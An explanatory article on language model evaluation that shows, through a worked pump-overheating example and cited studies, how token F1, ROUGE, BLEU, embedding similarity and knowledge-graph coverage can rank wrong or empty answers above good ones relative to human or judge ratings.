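# Why similarity to a reference answer and knowledge-graph coverage can disagree with judged quality in language model evaluation

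## What a score for an answer is meant to measure

Language model evaluation measures how well a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, does a given task. An evaluator collects questions, runs the model on them and gives each answer a numerical score. People use the average score to choose between models or decide whether a change to a model helped. Two common ways to score an answer are to compare it with one known to be right and to count how many of the relevant things it mentions, but either method can score a wrong or empty answer above a good one.

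A score for an answer is an indirect measure of something that can't be observed directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks (published test sets for language models) and treats each as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer, and the metric is whether that answer exactly matches the stored one. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about the phenomenon. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a test can lack construct validity because it leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure or because it responds to something irrelevant. Counting the named parts in an answer has the first fault if the reader wanted an explanation, and counting the words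 it shares with a reference answer has the second, since the count changes with phrasing.

Exact matching suits GSM8K because the right answer is a number. It was also the most common metric in the review: 81.3% of the benchmarks used it at least in part, against 17.1% for marking by a language model and 13.0% for human ratings. Yet the most common response format was free text longer than a few words, which 46.4% of the benchmarks used for at least some questions. (The review covers papers up to 2024, and marking by language models has since become routine.)

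Free text is hard to score because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and changing one word can make it wrong. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, collected human ratings of answers to web questions and compared them with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the words that two texts share in the same order. One question asked for the definition of onomatopoeia. The reference answer defined it as a word that imitates a natural sound, and a system defined it as the naming of a thing by vocal imitation of its sound. Human raters accepted the system's answer, but its ROUGE-L score was only 0.23. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5. The reference answer can also be wrong. For the age at which a pregnant woman can feel the fetus move, it was 37 to 41 weeks, and systems that repeated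 this error got full marks.

### The pump example

The same difficulty arises in an invented example from a process plant. The reference answer is the one the evaluator has accepted as correct in advance.

- Question: "Why did pump P-101 overheat?"
- Reference answer: "A closed suction valve starved pump P-101 of liquid, so it ran dry and overheated."
- Answer A: "A closed discharge valve starved pump P-101 of liquid, so it ran dry and overheated."
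- Answer B: "With its inlet shut, P-101 had nothing to pump and no flow to carry heat away."
- Answer C: "The report on P-101 mentions the suction valve, dry running and overheating."

A careful reader ranks B first. B shares few words with the reference and doesn't mention a valve, but it explains why a pump without liquid gets hot, which the reference leaves out. A names the wrong valve. A pump takes in liquid on its suction side and pushes it out on its discharge side, so closing the discharge valve would trap liquid in the pump, not starve it. That can also overheat a pump, so someone who wasn't there could believe A and check the wrong end of the machine. C names the right parts but explains nothing. Whether A or C should come second depends on what the reader will do with the answer, since C is useless but not misleading.

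### Three kinds of score

Similarity scores compare the answer with the reference. String-overlap scores, such as BLEU, ROUGE and token F1, count the words or word sequences that the two share. Embedding similarity uses a model that turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related content get vectors close together. The score measures how close the two vectors are. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) points out that all scoring against a reference assumes that an answer more similar to the reference is a better answer.

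Coverage scores start from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "suction valve, feeds, P-101". Entity coverage is the share of a chosen set of entities (here the valve and the pump) that the answer names. Triple coverage is the share of a chosen set of triples that the answer states, including their relations. *ExpArt-KG* (Kato, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) measures the level of detail in descriptions of artworks by the share of art-related entities in the reference that the generated text also names. When a model was allowed to look things up in a knowledge graph of artworks, exact-match coverage rose from 14.8 to 40.7 out of 100, while BERTScore, an embedding similarity, rose only from 83.6 to 84.5. The rise in entity coverage is not evidence that the descriptions related those entities to one another correctly.

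The third method is a rubric, a written list of criteria with points. A human rater or a judge (a language model that marks answers) applies it. Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026), in *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams*, had a judge mark answers about a piping diagram from 1 to 5 on relatedness, completeness, correctness and coherence, with the reference answer in view. Unlike the other two methods, a rubric can specify the qualities that a reader cares about, but the rater or judge may mark an answer wrongly.

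### Correctness, completeness, causal sufficiency and clarity

An answer is correct if what it says in reply to the question is true, complete if it contains everything the question called for, and clear if the intended reader can follow it. An answer can easily have one of these qualities without the others, and evaluators who collect ratings often ask about each one separately. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, asked human raters to judge correctness and, separately, informativeness, by which they mean enough relevant information without padding. *Rule2Text* (2025), on plain-language explanations of rules found in knowledge graphs, goes further and excludes readability from the correctness rating.

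Alimin and Schweidtmann score answers about engineering diagrams on four criteria and report the mean as "response accuracy", so an answer with the wrong pressure can still get a good part of the available credit for being on topic. In one of their examples, the reference is "10 bar" and the model answers "5 bar". Under their rubric, the answer is incorrect but still related, partly complete and coherent. In a real case from their tests, a model described a safety valve in detail but gave the wrong set pressure, and the judge gave it 0.2 for correctness and 0.6 for relatedness on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer who needs the pressure would not call the mean of such scores accuracy.

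An answer to a "why" question also needs causal sufficiency, which here means stating enough causes and links, in the right direction, for the effect to follow. This is separate from correctness. "A seized bearing created friction and heated the pump" would explain the overheating, but it is false of P-101. "The suction valve was closed" is true, but it doesn't explain why a closed valve would heat the pump. Causal sufficiency is also separate from completeness, since an answer can mention nearly every relevant item, as C does, and still lack it. "The pump overheated, so it ran dry" names two of the right events but reverses cause and effect. How many links are enough depends on the reader, since a pump engineer needs fewer than a newcomer.

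The same term has a different technical meaning in causal discovery, the field that infers cause and effect from data. There, a set of measured variables is causally sufficient when no two of them share an unobserved cause. This meaning has no bearing on whether an explanation is good enough.

Human raters may find it harder to agree on causal qualities than on most others. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) had language models fill in missing sentences in stories and articles, and two people rated 300 of the results on five criteria. Agreement was lowest for "narrative consistency", the criterion that includes causal structure. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.72 for coherence with the neighbouring sentences. Narrative consistency also covers timeline,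 characters and tone, so the low agreement cannot be attributed to causal structure alone.

### Correlation and AUROC

To find out whether a score tracks any of these qualities, an evaluator compares it with human judgements of the same answers. Correlation summarizes the comparison as a number between −1 and 1. It is near 1 when answers that people rate higher also get higher scores, near 0 when ratings and scores have no consistent relation, and negative when answers that people rate higher get lower scores.

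Three correlation coefficients are in common use. Pearson's r measures how closely the points fall on a straight line. Spearman's rho does the same after replacing every value with its rank. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. With nine models there are 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.67 means that 30 pairs agree and six are reversed.

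A high correlation does not show that the scores themselves are correct, because scores that are always half of what they should be still correlate perfectly. One system that is far better or far worse than the others can also inflate Pearson's r to a value arbitrarily close to 1, as *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes, drawing on earlier work on machine translation.

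AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits human judgements that are simply right or wrong. It is the chance that the score places a random right answer above a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Four right and five wrong answers make 20 such pairs; if the right answer scores higher in 15 of them, the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that wrong answers tend to score higher, which can happen if many of them resemble answer A. AUROC does not supply a pass mark, so anyone who wants to reject bad answers still has to choose one. If the evaluator pools all questions, most pairs compare answers to different questions, so a question with a very short reference can lower the AUROC.

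### Agreement on answers and agreement on systems

An evaluator can check a score against human judgement at two levels. Answer-level agreement is how well the score and human ratings agree on individual answers. System-level agreement is how well they agree on the ranking of models (or "systems") when each is averaged over a model's answers.

A metric can correlate with human judgement much more strongly across systems than on individual outputs. In machine translation, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human judgement was above 0.9 across systems translating into English, but below 0.5 on single segments. On the web questions, Chaganty and colleagues found that ROUGE-L followed human judgement well across systems, but its correlation on one system's individual answers was only 0.31.

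Averaging explains much of this. Suppose model X answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and model Y answers 800. A judge who gets a random 30% of verdicts wrong will pass about 540 of X's answers and 620 of Y's. The gap shrinks, but the order is still right because the judge's error rate is the same for both models. Now suppose a second judge's only mistakes are to pass 210 of X's 400 wrong answers. This judge is right about 1,790 of the 2,000 answers, nearly 90%, but ranks X first, 810 to 800.

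Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *JuStRank* that the number of errors a judge makes matters less for a ranking than how those errors are spread across the systems. They tested 48 judges on answers from 63 systems, counting each way of prompting a model as a separate judge. The judges that did better on an established test of single comparisons did not always rank the systems better.

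Weak agreement with human votes on single answers averages out for some judges when models are ranked, but not for others. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for one of two anonymous models. All five agreed weakly with the individual votes, with a median kappa of 0.22, but their rankings of the nine models differed widely. Two judges reached a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, which means two reversed pairs of models out of 36, and one reached 0.17, which means 15. Some of the weak agreement on single answers must come from the voters, since each pair had only one vote. That cannot explain the spread in the rankings, because all five judges were compared with the same votes.

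Which level matters depends on the use. Someone picking a model needs the ranking to be right, but a good system-level figure doesn't help someone filtering out bad answers before a customer reads them, who needs the score to work on each answer.

Even for picking a model, the system-level correlation can make a score look better than it is, because it depends on which systems are included. A high correlation is easier to get with a large and varied set, as *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes, since almost any score can separate a very weak system from a very strong one. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) found evaluators with high overall correlations that ranked systems well only within particular ranges of ability. For pairs of summarization systems with the small score differences that researchers usually report, the best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement in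 *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) was close to 0.

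## Scoring by shared words and by embedding similarity

ROUGE and the other similarity scores differ in what they count as a match, but none of them measures whether the answer and the reference make the same claim.

### Token F1

Token F1 compares the words in an answer with the words in the reference and ignores their order. The usual procedure comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a set of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions. *BOS Summary* (2026) still applies this procedure to questions from a dialogue.

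The evaluator puts both texts in lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". This leaves two lists of tokens, which here are words and numbers. Precision is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in the answer. Recall is the number of shared tokens divided by the number in the reference. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

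Token-level F1 equals twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in both texts. If a question has several references, the evaluator scores the answer against each one and keeps the highest score.

In the pump example, the reference has 15 tokens if the articles stay in and P-101 counts as one token.

- A, which names the wrong valve, also has 15 tokens and shares 14 of them. Precision and recall are both 14/15, so F1 is 0.93.
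- C, which names the parts but explains nothing, has 12 tokens and shares five: "P-101", "suction", "valve", "dry" and "and". F1 is 10/27, or 0.37.
- B, which a careful reader ranks first, has 16 tokens and shares three: "P-101", "pump" and "and". F1 is 6/31, or 0.19.

Token F1 therefore ranks the best answer last. The standard procedure also removes articles, which changes the scores to 0.93, 0.42 and 0.20 but does not change the order.

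Token F1 works better on the short answers in SQuAD. To estimate human performance, *SQuAD* treats one person's answer as the prediction and other people's answers to the same question as references. People matched a reference exactly 77.0% of the time, and their average F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches were over words that didn't matter, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair gets an F1 of 0.67, which is reasonable partial credit for a harmless difference. In a full sentence, however, a single word can decide whether the answer is right, and token F1 gives that word the same weight as any other.

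### ROUGE and BLEU

ROUGE and BLEU take some account of word order. Both use n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words.

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a set of scores for summaries. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the summary, which is a form of recall. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this sequence by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the summary gives precision. The evaluator can combine the two with equal weight, as in token F1, or give recall more weight.

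Lin illustrates the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman" and the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one two-word sequence with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score even though the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5, because the first has three words in the reference's order and the second has only two. ROUGE-L can therefore detect a change of meaning that comes from reordering words, but not one that comes from replacing a word. Answer A keeps 14 of its 15 words in the reference's order and again scores 0.93.

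*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the BLEU score for machine translation. It measures precision rather than recall. For each n from 1 to 4, the evaluator calculates the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so an answer that repeats "valve" ten times gets no credit for the extra copies. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares (the fourth root of their product) multiplied by a brevity penalty.

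The penalty is necessary because a one-word answer has perfect precision if its word occurs in the reference. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, compares the penalty to a cheating detector. It equals 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference. For a shorter answer, it is

e^(1 − r/c)

where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer. "A closed suction valve" would be a correct reply to the pump question, if a brief one, and all its n-grams occur in the reference. But it has four tokens against 15, so the penalty reduces its BLEU from 1 to 0.06. Its token F1 is 0.42, still more than double B's.

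The table gives the scores of the three pump answers, calculated with articles kept and punctuation ignored. The ROUGE scores weight precision and recall equally.

| Answer | Token F1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong valve | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| C: names parts, explains nothing | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B: correct explanation | 0.19 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

B and C both get a BLEU of 0 because BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is 0 if any of its parts is 0. B shares no two-word sequence with the reference, and C shares no three-word sequence. These zeros come partly from misusing BLEU, which Papineni describes as aggregating its counts over many sentences. Evaluators who apply it to single answers often add a small amount to the counts to avoid zeros.

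Adding references with other wordings would help B. If one of them mentioned a shut inlet, B's token F1 would go up. But the extra references wouldn't lower A's score when the evaluator keeps the best match.

### Cosine similarity of embeddings

Embedding similarity is meant to recognize that "inlet" and "suction" are related. A model called an encoder turns the answer and the reference into vectors separately. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports that these vectors contain around 1,000 numbers for most encoders of the BERT type (an older family of language models) and around 4,000 for most built on large language models.

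The evaluator then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It multiplies each number in one vector by the corresponding number in the other, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

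As Cao points out, the cosine is a sum with one term per dimension (each position in the vector). A few dimensions that encode an important difference can therefore have little effect on the sum if many others encode what the texts have in common. Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers, two for subject matter and one whose sign showed which valve was closed.

- The reference is (5, 5, 1).
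- A copy with the wrong valve is (5, 5, −1), and its cosine with the reference is 0.96.
- A correct restatement that covers the subject a little differently is (5, 2, 1), and its cosine is 0.92.

The wrong copy scores higher even though this encoder records which valve was closed. The dimensions of real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings, but similarity is calculated the same way.

### BERTScore

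*BERTScore* (2019) compares the two texts token by token instead of reducing each to a single vector. An encoder gives every token a vector that also depends on the rest of the sentence, so "closed" gets different vectors in "closed valve" and "closed account". For each token in the reference, the evaluator finds the most similar token in the answer, then averages the cosines to get recall. Matching each answer token to the reference in the same way gives precision, and F1 combines the two as before. The evaluator can also give rare words more weight than common ones.

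BERTScore matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already matched. ROUGE-1 pairs a token with at most one other, and only if the two are identical. A wrong word can therefore lower BERTScore less than token F1. In answer A, the closest match for "suction" is probably "discharge", since both describe a valve on the same pump. If their cosine similarity were 0.8 and the other 14 tokens matched perfectly, BERTScore recall would be 14.8/15, or 0.99, compared with 0.93 for token F1. In practice the other tokens would match slightly less well, because their vectors would also reflect the changed word.

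Raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale, so some evaluators rescale them. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the formula (P − b)/(1 − b) for precision P, and the same for recall, where b is a baseline, usually the score of unrelated sentences. With a baseline of 0.85, raw values of 0.91 and 0.95 become 0.40 and 0.67. Rescaling makes the gap easier to read but doesn't change how answers rank on precision or recall.

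### Why a wrong answer can be closer than a right one

People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, for example by adding "not" or replacing "increase" with "decrease", but they change most of the words when they restate it faithfully. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this difference with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct tokens that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. In the test texts, natural reversals had an index of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements had about 0.06. In the pump example, the index is 0.88 for A and 0.11 for B.

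The failure of string overlap needs no further explanation. An encoder, however, could in principle learn that "not" matters more than "the". What it learns depends on its training and on the tests its developers want it to do well on. Cao notes that popular encoder benchmarks lean towards retrieval, classification and clustering, where placing texts on the same topic close together often helps.

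Even the human ratings used to test encoders depend heavily on topic. On the standard scale, as Cao restates it from 0 to 1, 0 means different topics and 0.2 means the same topic but no equivalence. A rating of 0.6 means that the texts are roughly equivalent but some important information differs or is missing, which is true of Answer A. An encoder that reproduced these ratings perfectly would still give A about 0.6, because the ratings measure similarity, not correctness.

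In a standard test set, people rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Cao compared the first sentence with this paraphrase and with a negation of the first sentence. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation the higher cosine, and the ninth gave both 0.95. Over many such pairs, however, the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77% of the time on average when people had rated the original and paraphrase as nearly equivalent (0.8 to 1). When they had rated them 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time.

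Topic was already known to affect earlier metrics. In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) treated ROUGE-1 and BERTScore as sets of matched tokens and examined which kinds of match produced the score. They used summaries in which experts had marked every phrase that expressed the same information as a phrase in the reference. On average, matches between these phrases contributed only 25% of the ROUGE score and 15% of BERTScore.

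Deutsch and Roth also sorted the matches by grammar. On the same summaries, words that indicate the topic, such as nouns and names, accounted for 70.6% of ROUGE and 57.9% of BERTScore. Matches of a verb together with its subject or object accounted for 2.2% and 0.9%. Common words such as "the" also contributed a great deal, and the categories overlap. The 2.2% and 0.9% probably understate how much information the summaries share, because the method doesn't count "ran" and "sprinted" as a match. The 25% and 15% don't have this problem, since experts decided which phrases meant the same.

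### Controlled tests of wording and meaning

A test must vary meaning and wording separately to show which one an encoder responds to. Frias did this with a crossed design. Each original text has four variants, which keep or reverse its meaning in wording that is either close to the original or far from it. For "A closed suction valve starved the pump", the four variants could be as follows.

| | Near wording | Distant wording |
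|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | A shut suction valve starved the pump. | P-101 got no liquid because its inlet was blocked. |
| Opposite meaning | A closed suction valve did not starve the pump. | P-101 had plenty of liquid, since nothing blocked its inlet. |

The texts were short instructions and statements from software and clinical work. One task was to tell whether two hypotheses were distinct, and the other was to tell whether a constraint survived a rewrite. Each task had ten originals and ten pairs in each of the four cells, for 80 pairs across both tasks. Frias ran nine encoder configurations based on seven models.

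All nine distinguished similar from dissimilar wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.975 to 1.000. When word overlap was roughly constant, their AUROC for distinguishing the same meaning from the opposite meaning ranged from 0.440, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.815.

The encoders would have looked far worse if the test had not matched word overlap. When people write examples naturally, texts with the opposite meaning tend to be close in wording to the original, while texts with the same meaning tend to be distant. With only such examples, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, meaning that every text with the opposite meaning scored above every text with the same meaning. Reversing a text's meaning moved its vector less than restating it in all 180 unmatched comparisons. Once Frias matched the word overlap, the reversal moved the vector more in 29 of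 36 comparisons.

So the two strongest encoders do distinguish total reversals of meaning from paraphrases with the same high word overlap, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 across the two tasks. This is good evidence against the claim that embeddings can't represent negation at all, but it is of limited use for grading answers. A correct answer may share few words with the reference while a wrong one shares many, and that difference in wording can outweigh the difference in meaning.

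Frias also tested a ready-made evaluator from LlamaIndex, a software library for building applications on language models. The evaluator accepts an answer if its cosine similarity with the reference is at least 0.8. On the test pairs, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder, and its acceptance rate for right answers was only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points higher. Adjusting the cutoff would not solve the problem, because the best cutoffs for near and distant wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median difference of 0.264.

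These numbers are rough. With ten pairs in a cell, the 95% confidence interval for the best AUROC of 0.90 is 0.73 to 1.00. One annotator labelled the pairs, one model generated them, and the grader was never tested on answers to real questions. The near-perfect separation by wording also depends on how far apart the near and distant texts were. There is good evidence that the failure exists, but the acceptance rates may not carry over to other questions.

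Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) ran a larger test with swapped facts instead of reversals. Their paper, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, studies how to tell when a model is unsure by comparing several of its answers to the same question. They copied 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each copy, as when "The capital of France is Paris" becomes "The capital of France is Madrid". A general-purpose encoder gave the contradictory pairs a mean cosine similarity of 0.91.

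A mean of 0.91 shows a problem with fixed cutoffs, because the average swapped fact would pass one set at 0.8. It doesn't prove that the encoder ranks wrong answers above correct ones, since correct paraphrases might have scored even higher. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) makes that comparison with another encoder. Each test item has a passage, a near-copy with one altered fact and a longer rewrite meant to keep all the facts. In one item, the near-copy replaces magnesium with beryllium in a sentence about charged particles near a metal surface. The altered copies had a mean cosine of 0.99 with the passages, and the faithful rewrites had 0.83. The encoder placed the altered copy closer to the passage than the rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 cases.

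That rate is much worse than in Cao's test, where the paraphrase scored higher than the negation about three times in four. The different encoders and kinds of edit may explain part of the gap, and so may the wording. The polar bear paraphrase keeps most of the original's words, whereas Adeola's rewrites are about five times as long as the passages they restate. The average deficit was 0.12 among the least expanded rewrites and 0.22 among the most expanded. A correct but verbose answer could lose similarity in the same way when the reference is terse.

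### Edited knowledge graphs

Knowledge graphs offer a more systematic way to control what a text states. *Semantic-KG* (Wei, Morrell and colleagues, 2025) takes a small part of a graph and deletes or replaces nodes (entities) or edges (the relations between them). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then writes the original and edited versions as prose. To keep the prose faithful to the graph, the researchers retain a text only if a model can rebuild exactly the right triples from it. They used four graphs, Codex (general knowledge), FinDKG (finance), Globi (biology) and Oregano (biomedicine).

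A scoring method has to judge whether two texts are similar, meaning that both were written from the same graph, or whether one comes from an edited graph. Here F1 combines precision and recall over "similar" verdicts, not over tokens as before. Half of the pairs are similar, so a method that labeled every pair similar would score 0.67. The table compares an OpenAI encoder, text-embedding-3-large, with GPT-4o as a judge.

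| Edit | Graph | Encoder | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted edges | Codex | 0.880 | 0.585 |
| Deleted edges | FinDKG | 0.735 | 0.652 |
| Deleted edges | Globi | 0.700 | 0.684 |
| Deleted edges | Oregano | 0.762 | 0.738 |
| Replaced edges | Codex | 0.884 | 0.731 |
| Replaced edges | FinDKG | 0.690 | 0.852 |
| Replaced edges | Globi | 0.753 | 0.774 |
| Replaced edges | Oregano | 0.655 | 0.943 |

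The encoder was clearly better on deleted edges in Codex, but its lead on the other three graphs was within or close to the margin of error. The four other language models scored only 0.66 to 0.68 on deleted edges in Codex, about what they would have scored by calling everything similar. On replaced edges, GPT-4o scored much higher in finance and biomedicine but lower in general knowledge.

The comparison somewhat favors the encoder. Wei and colleagues chose its cutoff to maximize F1 on part of the data, whereas the language models were asked whether two texts were semantically similar. Someone could reasonably answer yes even if one of two long descriptions left out a few relations. In Codex, the deletions removed an average of 2.6 of about 12 edges. GPT-4o is also old by the standards of late 2026, so its scores are weak evidence about the best current judges.

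Replaced edges matter most for scoring explanations, because they correspond to sentences that name the right things but relate them wrongly. "Drug A treats disease X" and "Drug A causes a side effect similar to disease X" mention the same drug and disease but mean different things. On replaced edges in FinDKG, ROUGE-1 had an F1 of 0.061, so it can have recognized no more than a few percent of the pairs that did match. The cutoff that worked best on the validation data evidently failed on the test data. When an edit deleted an entity, string overlap and embeddings often did as well as the language models or better. They may be good enough for checking whether two texts mention the same things.

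### Encoders trained for negation or facts

One possible fix is to replace the encoder with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. However, these models have trouble with differences in length. Hoche and colleagues found a mean similarity of only 0.29 between pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". The mean was 0.27 when they compared a full correct sentence with a bare reference answer such as "Paris". Switching to an NLI model could therefore lead an evaluator to reject right answers instead of accepting wrong ones.

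Cao keeps the encoder as it is and changes the weight of each dimension in the cosine. The method uses sets of three sentences (an original, a paraphrase and a negation) to calculate how much each dimension helps rank the paraphrase above the negation. Dimensions that help more get exponentially larger weights. In the three-number example above, multiplying the number for the valve by 3 would reduce the cosine of the wrong copy from 0.96 to 0.69 and leave the correct restatement at about 0.93.

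On eight general-purpose encoders, re-weighting raised the rate of choosing the paraphrase over a simple negation from 77.3% to 81.9% on average, but lowered correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point. In a harder test, the encoder must pick the correct paraphrase from three sentences that combine negations with antonyms, so guessing gives 33%. Weights learned from simple negation raised average accuracy on this test only from 58.6% to 61.0%. With weights learned from 200 examples of the harder test, accuracy rose from 59% to 74%, and 1,000 examples added little more. The method evidently needs examples of the kind of error it is supposed to detect. Replacing "suction" with "discharge" is not a negation, so there is no reason to expect these weights to help with answer A.

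Hoche and colleagues trained a new encoder that reads the question together with the answer, so it can learn which part of the answer matters. If the question is about a country's capital, for example, the encoder can give more weight to the city's name. They sampled several answers to each question from one language model and used another to label each answer right or wrong against the reference. Training then pulled the right answers to a question closer together and pushed the wrong ones away. This method needs no human labels for pairs of answers, but the encoder can pick up mistakes from the labelling model.

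With the new encoder, the best method for detecting unreliable answers reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. AUROC here measures how well disagreement among a model's own answers predicts an error. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't directly measure how well the encoder would score an answer against a reference.

The most direct attempt to make an encoder sensitive to facts is Adeola's FOF-80M. Its training data pair each passage with a faithful rewrite and an altered near-copy, like those in the test. The alterations include changed names and numbers, swapped causes and effects, and reversed conditions. Training rewards the encoder for placing the rewrite closer to the passage than the near-copy is.

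The gap between the faithful rewrite and the altered copy moved in the right direction for 98.5% of test items. The rewrite ranked first for 29.37% of items, up from 0.42%, but the altered copy still ranked first for about 70%. The average gap rose from −0.165 to +0.033, turning positive only because the gaps were larger on items the encoder got right than on those it got wrong. Someone who read only the average would wrongly think that the encoder usually ranked the rewrite first.

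Training also introduced new errors. Since every rewrite in the training data was supposed to keep all the facts, the encoder learned to treat missing information as a difference. Experts gave one summary of a football article full marks for consistency with its source. Its similarity to the article was 0.91 with the original encoder but 0.45 with FOF-80M, apparently because the summary left out details. Across 1,600 summaries, the correlation between similarity and expert ratings of consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02. A short correct answer could score low against a long reference for the same reason.

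The opposite error occurred when a text named the right people but misstated the relations between them. A summary of an article about Liverpool's football club mentioned the correct players, manager and stadium but made false claims about one player and drug use. Experts gave it 2 out of 5 for consistency. Its similarity score was 0.41 with the original encoder and 0.89 with FOF-80M.

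## How similarity scores compare with judgements of real answers

The tests above change one thing at a time, but real answers differ in several ways at once, such as their length, the numbers they give and whether they add details nobody asked for. To find out how well similarity works on real answers, several research groups have scored the same answers by similarity and by judgement, with people as judges in some studies and a language model in others. When the judge is a language model, a disagreement shows only that two automatic methods differ, unless there is an independent way to tell which one is right.

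### Short references and long answers

Alimin and Schweidtmann made this comparison while testing ChatP&ID, their chat tool for piping diagrams. They wrote 19 questions about one diagram, with a reference answer for each, and gave the questions to twelve language models. They calculated the cosine similarity between each answer and its reference, and used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the answers. They used no human raters.

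One question asked for the set pressure of a safety valve, which is the pressure at which the valve opens.

- GPT-5 replied "6.0 bar". The similarity was 1.00, and the judge gave full marks.
- Claude Opus 4.1 gave the same pressure and added correct details. The similarity was only 0.58, but the judge again gave full marks.
- Claude Haiku 3.5 gave the detailed but wrong answer mentioned earlier, which got 0.2 for correctness from the judge. The similarity was about the same as for Opus.

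No similarity cutoff could reliably separate the second answer from the third. The judge was clearly right here, since anyone can check the number against the diagram.

Ten of the 19 questions asked for facts like this one, with reference answers such as "10 bar" or "4.0 m". Similarity was lower on these than on any other kind of question, and well below the judge's marks. The other nine asked about flow paths, the effects of a change or the process as a whole, and had longer reference answers. On these nine, similarity was closer to the judge's average mark, but that doesn't prove that it detected errors in the longer answers. Most similarity values were near the top of the scale, and the only marks to compare them with came from GPT-5-mini, which was also one of the models under test.

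Token F1 shows how much length alone can matter. Suppose the reference has r tokens, and a right answer contains all of them among its a tokens. Precision is then r/a and recall is 1, so

F1 = 2r / (r + a)

The reference "6.0 bar" has two tokens. A correct 20-word sentence that contains both gets an F1 of 4/22, or 0.18, while the wrong answer "5.0 bar" gets 0.5 because it shares the word "bar". A correct answer that repeats the whole reference scores below 0.5 once it is more than three times as long as the reference. Extra words lower F1 much less when the reference is long. For example, adding 18 words to a 40-word reference lowers it to 0.82.

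This effect put a weak model at the top of a leaderboard of Arabic models, and human raters exposed the mistake. *BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models on 13 kinds of task, scoring translations with BLEU and everything else with a form of ROUGE-L. SILMA-9B came first, ahead of several much larger models. When the researchers read samples of the output, they found that SILMA's answers were generally terse and the other models' answers were long. When the reference answer to a question was "Paris", SILMA wrote only "Paris", while other models wrote 25 words or more.

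Three people then rated every model's answers to 254 questions from 0 to 3. GPT-4o moved from fifth place to first, and SILMA dropped to 18th. Length was only one cause. Many references were too short to contain a matching sequence of three or four words, so BLEU was often 0 even when the words were right. Arabic also attaches "the" to the noun, so "book" and "the book" don't match as words.

On question answering, the correlation with human ratings was 0.34 for ROUGE and 0.41 for BERTScore. Al-Matham and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the short answer from each output and scored only those answers. The correlations rose to 0.81 for ROUGE and 0.85 for BERTScore. Since the outputs and human ratings hadn't changed, the extra text around the answers must have caused much of the original disagreement.

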